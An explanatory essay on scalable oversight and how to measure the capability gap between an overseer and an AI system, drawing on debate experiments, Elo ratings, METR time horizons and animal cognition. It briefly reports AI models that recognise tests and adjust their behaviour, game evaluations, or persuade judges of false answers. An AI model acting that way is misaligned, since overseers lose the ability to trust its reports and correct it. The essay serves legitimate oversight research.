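# Measuring the capability gap between an overseer and an AI system

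## Overseers, AI systems and the gap between them

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems that are more capable than the people or AI models supervising them. Nine mathematicians were in roughly that position in May 2026, when they judged a proof by an internal OpenAI model. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows barely faster than $n$, and most specialists agreed. The model disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of $n$, arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number (OpenAI, 2026).

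*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shortened version of the AI-generated proof and a reflection from each of its nine authors. Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to build a counterexample but made no progress. Timothy Gowers lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Melanie Matchett Wood doubted that the proof was beyond human reach. She believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and they had spent as long on the problem as they later spent on the model's answer. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Wood also warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has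 a proof than to produce a correct one.

The mathematicians here were the *overseer*, meaning the person, group or AI model that judges another system's work, together with any help it has. OpenAI's model was the *overseen system*, the AI system whose work the overseer judges, and usually the more capable of the two. The *capability gap* is the difference between them on a stated ability under stated conditions. The term means little without both. The model was better than everyone at finding this proof. Litt could still check it without much trouble, but Gowers could not have done so in the same time.

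The term "scalable oversight" is about ten years old, and its meaning has changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of training AI well with limited human oversight. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) combines the two ideas. In its definition, the overseer has far fewer resources than the system, and its judgement must be reliable even where it cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses.

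### Debate and consultancy

Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which is right. The hope is that the debaters will narrow a hard question down to a disagreement small enough for the judge to settle. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technical matters, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. The debates helped, but the judges were still far from dependable, since random guessing would have scored 50%. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from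 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and a judge questions the system. Michael and colleagues introduced the method as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). It is also close to everyday chatbot use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. Carro and colleagues found no benefit from consultancy, as their human judges went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When people did the arguing in Michael and colleagues' study, judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. With AI systems arguing, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to tell apart. Part of the reason is that the AI systems of 2023 were bad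 at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy look safer than it was.

Experimenters need a gap before they can test either method, and they have produced it in different ways. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a text that only the debaters could read. This is a gap in information, and giving the judge the text would close most of it. Carro and colleagues withheld nothing from the judges, but chose people without expertise in the topics and AI models that rank below the debater on public benchmarks. The kind of gap seems to matter, since Carro and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that debate tends to help when the judge lacks a text that the debaters have, but that without such an advantage it does not consistently beat a judge who answers the question alone.

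Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments of this kind. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### Why researchers want a number

A company that has one model review another model's code must decide whether the reviewer is good enough, and knowing only that it is "somewhat weaker" doesn't settle this. The company would also like to know in advance when the reviewer will stop being good enough, since the next system may arrive within months. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to answer both questions by estimating the probability that oversight succeeds from the capabilities of both sides. They express these capabilities as Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends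 research of this sort, in particular for chains in which each AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one. It also notes a problem that capability ratings don't address: nobody has verified that the AI overseers are themselves aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend.

Engels and colleagues also want numbers for the sake of safety standards. They observe that guarantees about oversight have mostly been qualitative, while other dangerous technologies have numerical limits. They cite a US limit of one core-damage event per 10,000 years of operation for a nuclear reactor and a fatality rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour for aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for large aeroplanes, each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less, a figure ten thousand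 times lower. A standard for AI oversight would also have to specify whether its limit applies to each way of failing or to all of them together.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks, though, because a human overseer of an AI system is much more like the pilot than like the hydraulic pump. The same guidance describes numerical estimates of crew and maintenance errors as not currently feasible. Where safety depends on a pilot noticing a warning and acting on it, the FAA does not ask for a probability. The manufacturer instead has to show that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists then judge whether this holds, using a simulator if necessary. The FAA also does not generally accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophe is improbable enough, because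 the inputs are too uncertain.

### What limits oversight today

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an AI that takes too many actions for people to investigate them all, though a person could understand any one of them after enough investigation. Shlegeris thinks this problem is more central than the one people who write about scalable oversight often picture, in which no human could ever understand the AI's actions. For example, a reviewer with a 40-hour week and 2,000 AI-written code changes has 72 seconds for each. If one change contains a security hole that takes an hour to find, the reviewer will miss it. With only 20 changes to read, the reviewer would have two hours for each and would find it. On this view, scalable oversight aims to get better judgement from each hour of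 human time.

Shlegeris grants that some actions may be so subtle that checking one would cost more than the entire AI project, which makes checking it impossible in practice. The argument therefore depends on a forecast that much of the danger will come from early systems not much smarter than people, whose harmful actions would be exposed by a very expensive investigation. Someone who expects a rapid jump far beyond human ability has less reason to accept the argument. Extra time also may not prevent some failures. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in consultancies with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, and another hour with the same consultant might not reveal it.

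A measurement of the gap is incomplete unless it includes the overseer's time budget, because a gap at two minutes per action may vanish at two days per action. The mathematician Victor Wang remarked that the unit distance proof was relatively easy to verify because it fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to spend their time on the details of a longer one.

Cost can also stop an organisation from doing oversight that it is able to do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight an activity needs and how much it gets. This is separate from the capability gap. A company with excellent reviewers may have a small capability gap but a large oversight gap because it ships code before they have read it.

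In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on whether AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. In its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute says that existing techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last. For example, current models write out much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and they have only a limited ability to game evaluations. The report describes more than twenty ways in which such properties could erode. One is already visible, as leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour.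 The experts disagreed about others, including whether developers will move to designs that reason in internal states with no readable text.

These are expert judgements, not a measured trend, and they concern something less demanding than scalable oversight. In a note to a summary of the report, Taylor (2026) explains that "oversight" there means detecting unwanted behaviour or properties, whereas scalable oversight requires methods robust enough to train superhuman systems. The report suggests that a gap can widen even when the system's abilities don't grow. If a model stops reasoning in readable text, its overseer loses a source of evidence and immediately becomes less effective.

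### Terms from comparative psychology

Comparative psychologists, who study how behaviour and cognition differ between species, have the longest record of measuring gaps between unlike minds. Edward Thorndike was timing cats as they escaped from puzzle boxes in the 1890s, and the modern form of the field is also called comparative cognition. In animal research, people design tests for less capable animals such as crows and chimpanzees, whereas an AI overseer must design tests for a more capable system and may not know what that system would find hard.

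*Competence* is what a subject is able to do, and *performance* is what it does in a particular test. Researchers have asked since 1978 whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others, an ability known as theory of mind. Some experiments on whether chimpanzees understand what another individual can see gave negative results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* recounts that researchers often went on believing in the ability and blamed the experiments for being badly designed or too remote from a chimpanzee's natural life. They may well have been right, since contextual variables such as hunger, eyesight or unfamiliar apparatus can lower a score. But almost any failure can be excused this way, and then no result would count against the ability.

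A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the ability its designers say it measures. For example, crows drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. The number of cracked nuts doesn't show whether crows have learned to use cars as nutcrackers, because they may have been dropping nuts onto hard surfaces since long before there were cars. An experimenter can test this by comparing how often crows drop nuts when a car is approaching and when the road is empty, while allowing for the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree. Cristol and colleagues tested the idea in 1997 and concluded that crows do not use cars as nutcrackers. Success alone rarely shows which mental process an animal is using, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Alex Taylor and colleagues, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes,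 therefore want researchers to record an animal's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. In a survey of 210 researchers in comparative cognition, about 90% agreed that replications are important and 79% disagreed that the field had done enough of them. When chimpanzee experiments on theory of mind have failed to replicate, researchers have regularly attributed the failure to some change in the setting and continued to accept the original finding. The published record also looks better because some studies are left out of it. The median researcher in the survey had published, or expected to publish, 80% of their studies, and some said they left others out because the results were negative or uninteresting.

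*Floor and ceiling effects* occur when scores bunch at the bottom or top of a test and hide a real difference. If chimpanzees judge quantity better than pigeons, a test in which each animal chooses between two piles of food may still not show it. With one piece against twenty, both species pick the larger pile nearly every time, and with nineteen against twenty, both are close to guessing. Only ratios in between could reveal the difference. Engels and colleagues describe the same effects in games, where an average toddler never wins at chess and two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, even if one is much more intelligent. Similarly, if an overseer catches every bug planted in a set of easy programs, its perfect score doesn't show how well it would catch subtler bugs.

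## Units for measuring a gap

Suppose an AI reviewer finds 60 of the 100 bugs in a test set, and the system it oversees finds 80. The system is 20 percentage points ahead. It also finds a third more bugs, misses half as many, and leads by about 170 Elo points if someone converts the scores into chess-style ratings. All of these numbers are correct, and for a single test it hardly matters which one a researcher reports. It matters more when measuring whether the gap has grown since last year, because the answer can depend on the unit.

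### What "twice as capable" would require

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning, and three of his types matter here.

| Scale | Harmless changes | Strongest statement it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | A is ahead of B | Places in a race |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | The gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and D | Degrees Celsius |
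| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | A has twice as much as B | Kilograms, seconds |

"Twice as capable" states a ratio, so it needs a scale with a true zero, meaning a score that stands for none of the ability. Celsius has no true zero because 0°C is only the freezing point of water, so water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C.

Ability scores usually support fewer kinds of comparison than Celsius temperatures do. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that they support claims about order and little else. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. If the examiner adds ten easy questions that both people answer correctly, the scores become 16 and 14 out of 20, and the lead shrinks from 50% to 14% even though neither person's ability has changed.

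Missed bugs, hours and dollars have a true zero, so it is valid to say "the overseer misses twice as many of these bugs". However, it doesn't follow that the overseer is half as capable.

### Percentage points, standard deviations and Elo

Percentage points assume that a point is worth the same everywhere on the test. Researchers who want to compare tests with different scoring often use a standardised difference instead:

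$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two average scores and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The IQ scale is similar, with 15 points to a standard deviation.

The value of $d$ depends on which group's standard deviation is used for $s$. A ten-point lead gives $d = 1$ if the standard deviation is ten and $d = 2$ if it is five. The problem gets worse with AI, since repeated runs of one model may score within a point or two of each other, and dividing by that small spread makes an ordinary lead look very large.

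An Elo gap translates directly into a chance of winning. If two ratings differ by $D$, the weaker side wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

The weaker side wins about 24% of the time at a gap of 200 Elo points, 9% at 400, and 1% at 800. Engels and colleagues note that the 10 and the 400 in the Elo formula are conventions from chess. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so Elo has no true zero, and a player rated 2,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,000. Engels and colleagues fit separate ratings for a model as overseer and as the system trying to evade oversight.

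Elo ratings can be converted to a ratio scale, though. In the Bradley-Terry model, from which Elo derives, each player has a strength $s = 10^{R/400}$, where $R$ is the rating, and a player of strength $s_1$ beats one of strength $s_2$ with probability $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$. A player of zero strength would always lose. Doubling a player's strength, which takes about 120 Elo points, doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. Lewis accepts "twice the odds of winning" as a real ratio but warns against reading more into it. If one model outscores another on coding problems 99.9% of the time, its odds are about 1,000 to 1, but it may not be anywhere near 1,000 times better at coding.

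The same mathematics turns test scores into Elo points by treating each question as an opponent. A score of $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$, and its rating relative to the test is $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$. A score of 50% gives 0, 60% gives 70, 89% gives 363, and 99% gives 798.

| Overseer | System | Gap in percentage points | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 70 |
| 89% | 99% | 10 | 435 |
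| 60% | 80% | 20 | 170 |
| 95% | 99.5% | 4.5 | 408 |

If an overseer and a system move from the first row to the second, the gap between them stays the same in percentage points but grows sixfold in Elo points. If they move from the third row to the last, the gap shrinks by three-quarters in one unit and more than doubles in the other. Two researchers could therefore use the same results to reach opposite conclusions about whether the gap is closing or widening.

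Percentage points and Elo points are both valid units, but they suit different questions. If a company has 1,000 equally important decisions to make, handing them from the overseer to the system would prevent 100 mistakes in each of the top two rows, so percentage points are the right unit for that choice. Elo points reflect how often the system is the one with the right answer when exactly one of the two is correct. If their errors are independent, that is 60% of the time in the top row and 92% in the second. This difference matters for predicting how the two would compare on harder material, because percentages compress differences near the ceiling.

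Elo ratings are also more sensitive to single answers when scores are near the maximum. On a 100-question test, one more correct answer adds 7 Elo points at a score of 50 and 122 at a score of 98, and a perfect score gives an infinite rating.

Percentage correct has another defect when the thing under test is an oversight method. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI claims. In their trial with school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would look excellent while providing no oversight. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by telling the truth:

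$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

The agent score difference (ASD) compares how strongly a judge believes an AI that argues for the true answer with how strongly it believes one that argues for the false answer. It is the natural logarithm of the first probability minus that of the second, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.29. A gullible judge that believes both AIs completely gets zero, which seems right. Because the logarithm becomes infinite at a probability of zero, in practice Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a squared-error score that stays finite.

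### Trials to learn and training compute

Comparative psychologists often count how many trials an animal needs to reach a fixed standard, such as 80% correct in two successive sessions. Trials have a true zero, so one species can need twice as many as another, but that doesn't make it half as good at learning. The count depends on the standard and on the animal's history. In Harry Harlow's experiments, published in 1949, rhesus monkeys at first learned slowly which of two objects hid food, but after hundreds of such problems they nearly always chose correctly from the second trial onwards.

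It isn't clear what counts as a trial for an AI system. A language model may pick up a new task from two examples in a prompt, after training on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. It seems to learn faster than people if we count only the examples in the prompt, but slower if we count the training text.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model it is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Training compute is a ratio scale, and developers know the figure before testing the model. It is attractive for experiments in which a small model oversees a large one.

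Training compute, however, measures an input rather than ability. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a tenfold compute gap between an old model and a new one doesn't mean the same thing as a tenfold gap between two models of the same design and year. Training compute also leaves out tools and the computing a system does while it answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created a gap by giving the arguing AI a calculator that the judge didn't have, which adds no training compute. There is also no comparable figure for a human overseer.

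### Age equivalents

An age equivalent is the age at which a typical child gets the same score as the subject. A description such as "as clever as a two-year-old child" is easier to picture than a standard deviation. Age equivalents go back to Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who in 1908 grouped test questions by the age at which most children can answer them.

Years have a true zero, but a year of age is not a fixed amount of ability. Children change much more between two and three than between fifteen and sixteen. On most tests the average score stops rising in adulthood, so scores above the highest adult average have no equivalent age. This makes years of age useless for measuring a system that is better than adults, which is the case scalable oversight is about.

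A single mental age makes sense for an ape only if tasks have the same order of difficulty for apes and children. If an ape passes a task most children pass at four and fails one most children pass at two, averaging gives a mental age of three. But a typical three-year-old would fail the first task and pass the second, so the average predicts the wrong result on both. The order does differ for real apes. In a battery of tests that Esther Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007, chimpanzees roughly matched children of two and a half on problems about objects and space, but did much worse on social ones. We can still say that an ape performs like a two-year-old on a particular memory test, as long as we name the test.

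### Hours of human work

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, also uses a human yardstick, but with an adult's working hours in place of a child's age. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the AI on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve for the probability of success $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:

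$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable AI, and $\beta$ is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At $p = 1/2$ the left side is zero, so the horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes. The best models had reached about an hour by March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

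Hours are a natural unit for a human overseer, whose own working time is limited. A manager with a 40-hour week can picture a system that does 27-hour jobs. Hours can also measure how much a better assistant helps a person. In the pilot experiment behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a program with the help of one of two Claude models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so it is legitimate to say they were 1.8 times as fast on that task.

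However, the ratio compares times, not abilities. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting difficulty rise with human time in whatever way fitted best. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI overseer with a 3-minute horizon is therefore much closer in ability to a system with a 30-minute horizon than a 30-minute overseer is to a 5-hour system, although both gaps are tenfold. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, recent progress looks like a fairly straight line. Lewis considers this essentially the same picture as METR's steep curve with a different vertical axis.

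The human times are also less certain than the word "hours" suggests. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. When METR (2026) released an enlarged task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the ordinary difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that stretches every human time equally should cancel out when one AI is compared with another, but not when an AI is compared with a human overseer working in actual hours.

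A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and AI agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so an AI with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An overseer cannot tell from the horizon which of these groups a given task belongs to.

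METR also warns that its hours are those of a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, who may need a day for something that a person familiar with the project does quickly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes the metric and compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models of September 2026 with company data on real internal work, which work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from the Epoch index, so they are not a METR measurement. Some of the difference may come from measuring task length by different people's working times, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by that alone, and METR itself finds that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

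METR's horizon tasks have clear success criteria, so a program can score them. Organisations most need an overseer for tasks that no program can score, so the November update added tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and that on coding and optimisation they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

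The horizons come mainly from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similar, but the horizons were very different, so an AI system has no single time horizon. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recount that human time was a poor predictor of which video-understanding tasks an AI would solve, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant work.

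## Whether a single scale can rank species or AI systems

Aristotle ordered animals by degrees of perfection. Medieval scholars extended his order into a ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*, that rose from minerals through plants and animals to human beings and angels. Comparative psychologists still used a secular version in the twentieth century, when they tested fish, rats, cats and monkeys and presented the scores as steps towards the human mind. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized this practice in their 1969 paper "Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology". They pointed out that evolution branches like a tree. Monkeys did not descend from cats, or cats from rats, so arranging the three in a line cannot show how intelligence evolved.

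That shows that the ladder is wrong as a history of the mind, but species could still be ranked by ability, just as engineers can rank cars by top speed without asking which model came first. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* quotes Terrence Deacon's more general doubt that anybody would rank dolphins, rabbits, moles, horses, bats and gibbons on one scale of ability to move. The paper replies that speed and endurance are measurable and matter to predators and prey. But this reply produces several scales, and the ranking depends on which one is used, since a horse runs faster than a mole but digs much worse.

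Anyone who wants one scale of cognitive ability has to defend four claims:

1. Scores on different tasks correlate.
2. They correlate because one underlying ability affects them all.
3. Species or AI systems have positions on a scale of that ability.
4. The distance between two positions predicts results on new tasks.

Someone choosing an overseer mainly needs to predict how well it will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. A number can predict that performance well even if it doesn't reflect a single ability. For example, a country's average income predicts both its infant mortality and the condition of its roads, though these have different immediate causes.

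### Individuals and species

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single variable, *g* for general intelligence, explained this pattern. Psychologists use *factor analysis* to look for a few hidden variables, or factors, that would produce the correlations between all pairs of tests. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between subjects. In people, one factor accounts for about half of the variation on batteries of 11 to 17 measures, as Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

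"Half the variation" sounds impressive, but the share depends on how many tests the battery contains. If $k$ tests have an average correlation of $r$, the first principal component takes at least

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

of the variation, and exactly that much when all the correlations are equal. Five completely unrelated tests still give 20%.

Animal researchers use a small *g* for a general factor in the differences between individuals of one species, and a capital *G* for a general factor in the differences between species. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If the healthier animals in every species did better on every test, but each species had its own special talent, there would be a *g* within each species and no *G* between them. There would be a *G* and no *g* if some species were better than others at everything, but individuals of the same species hardly differed.

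A factor found across AI models resembles *G* more than *g*, because it comes from comparing systems that developers built separately. Copies of a single released model all have the same parameters, so they have no lasting differences to correlate.

### How far abilities rise together in animals

In 2006 Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson looked for *G* in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It covered 24 genera of non-human primates and 30 procedures of nine kinds, including tool use and finding a way round a barrier. Some genera did better than others across the procedures, with the great apes ahead, and the analysis found no good evidence that any genus excelled at one kind of test. Because laboratories score their tests differently, the analysis used how the genera ranked on each procedure. It therefore supports a ranking of primates, but the distances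 between them depend on the statistical model.

Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, write that this overall score rises from lemurs and lorises to the great apes and that brain size predicts it. The score therefore partly restores the ladder's order, at least among primates. But people designed all the tests, and the great apes, which scored highest, are the animals most closely related to people.

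The evidence for *g* is weaker. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed it in 2017 and found the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence in mammals. But they still wanted proof that the statistical factor was intelligence, especially in primates. Schubiger and colleagues call the primate evidence mixed, because studies of tamarins, chimpanzees and orangutans support *g* but several other studies found no *g*. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between cognitive measures in non-human animals. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), so scores on one task account for about 3% of the variation in scores on another.

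Noisy tests may explain part of this low figure. If half the variation in each test's scores were noise (a reliability of 0.5), a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. Measured correlations can also be too high. Schubiger and colleagues warn that correlations between tasks may come from confounds such as motivation, since an animal that willingly approaches every apparatus has an advantage on every test.

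In Flaim and Blaisdell's study of 22 pigeons, the evidence for a single general ability depended on whether one task was included. The birds learned arbitrary pairs of pictures, adapted when the rewarded colour switched, remembered a colour for a few seconds and pecked a lit target as fast as they could. Analysing all four tasks together produced two components of nearly equal size, which explained 36% and 32% of the variation. One general ability would not produce that pattern. Without the reaction-time task, every measure contributed positively to a first component that explained 44–45% of the variation.

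Flaim and Blaisdell left it out because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. The remaining evidence is thin. There were only four measures, two of them from the same memory task, and learning the picture pairs hardly contributed to the first component. In mice, the first factor has explained 38–43% of the variance across five tasks, so by the formula above the average correlation is at most 0.29.

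Some researchers reject the idea of a single scale. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that there is not "one cognition" but many, each shaped by how a species lives. Their main cases are chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows. *More Than One Cognition*, a summary of the paper by the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, says each of these species is highly sophisticated in one domain but does poorly in others that researchers generally believe to be linked. These cases show that a species' overall rank may be a bad guide to how it will do on a particular task. They can't show that abilities are unrelated across animals in general, because the three species were chosen for their talents and even a fairly strong correlation leaves room for many exceptions.

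Studies of birds provide evidence both for and against a single scale. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, respond to Euan Macphail's claim that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can all track a hidden object while its container moves behind screens, which lemurs and ring doves cannot. The same three groups can also infer that food is under the second of two cups if the first is empty, which rats and hamsters apparently cannot. These two abilities seem to have increased together in distantly related groups. But within the crow family, species that store food do better than those that don't on a spatial task and only equally well on a colour task.

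### One ability or many

Even a strong correlation between tests would not show that a single ability lies behind them. Godfrey Thomson made this point against Spearman in 1916. Suppose a mind has no general ability, only 100 small, independent ones, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then have about 25 of their 50 abilities in common, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. On a battery of 11 such tests, the first component accounts for about 55% of the variation, which is close to the human figure.

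Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises the same problem for AI. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. The article describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" one, developers have to work on each ability separately, but the abilities still rise together because customers want them all.

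Benchmark scores would look almost the same whether AI skills improve together because they share a common cause or only because developers work on all of them. The difference would show up in skills that nobody has tried to improve. If the skills are linked only by developers' efforts, a model could get much better at writing code without getting better at finding subtle faults in another model's code.

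Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent view. The first principal component of its benchmark data accounted for about half of the variation and had a positive weight on every benchmark. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models good at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the models at the agentic end were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

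### What factor analyses of AI models find

AI benchmarks correlate with one another far more than animal tests do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks' rankings. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Much of this agreement could arise because models improve over time. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Similarly, a model from 2019 does worse than a model from 2025 on almost any benchmark. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested how much release date explains, using 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. After Krakauer subtracted the trend with release date from each benchmark, it still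 accounted for 77%. So models that beat the trend on one benchmark tended to beat it on the others.

| Subjects | Measures | Share of first factor or component | Average correlation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11–17 | about 50% | 0.45–0.47 |
| Mice | 5 | 38–43% | 0.23–0.29 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 4 | 44–45% | 0.25–0.27 |
| AI models | 5 | 90% | 0.88 |
| AI models, release-date trend removed | 5 | 77% | 0.71 |

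The last column applies the formula for the first component in reverse. Whether to remove the time trend depends on the purpose. If last year's model will oversee this year's, progress over time is part of the gap, so the trend should stay in the data. A company choosing between two models released in the same month learns more from the correlations with the trend removed.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The later group contains four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

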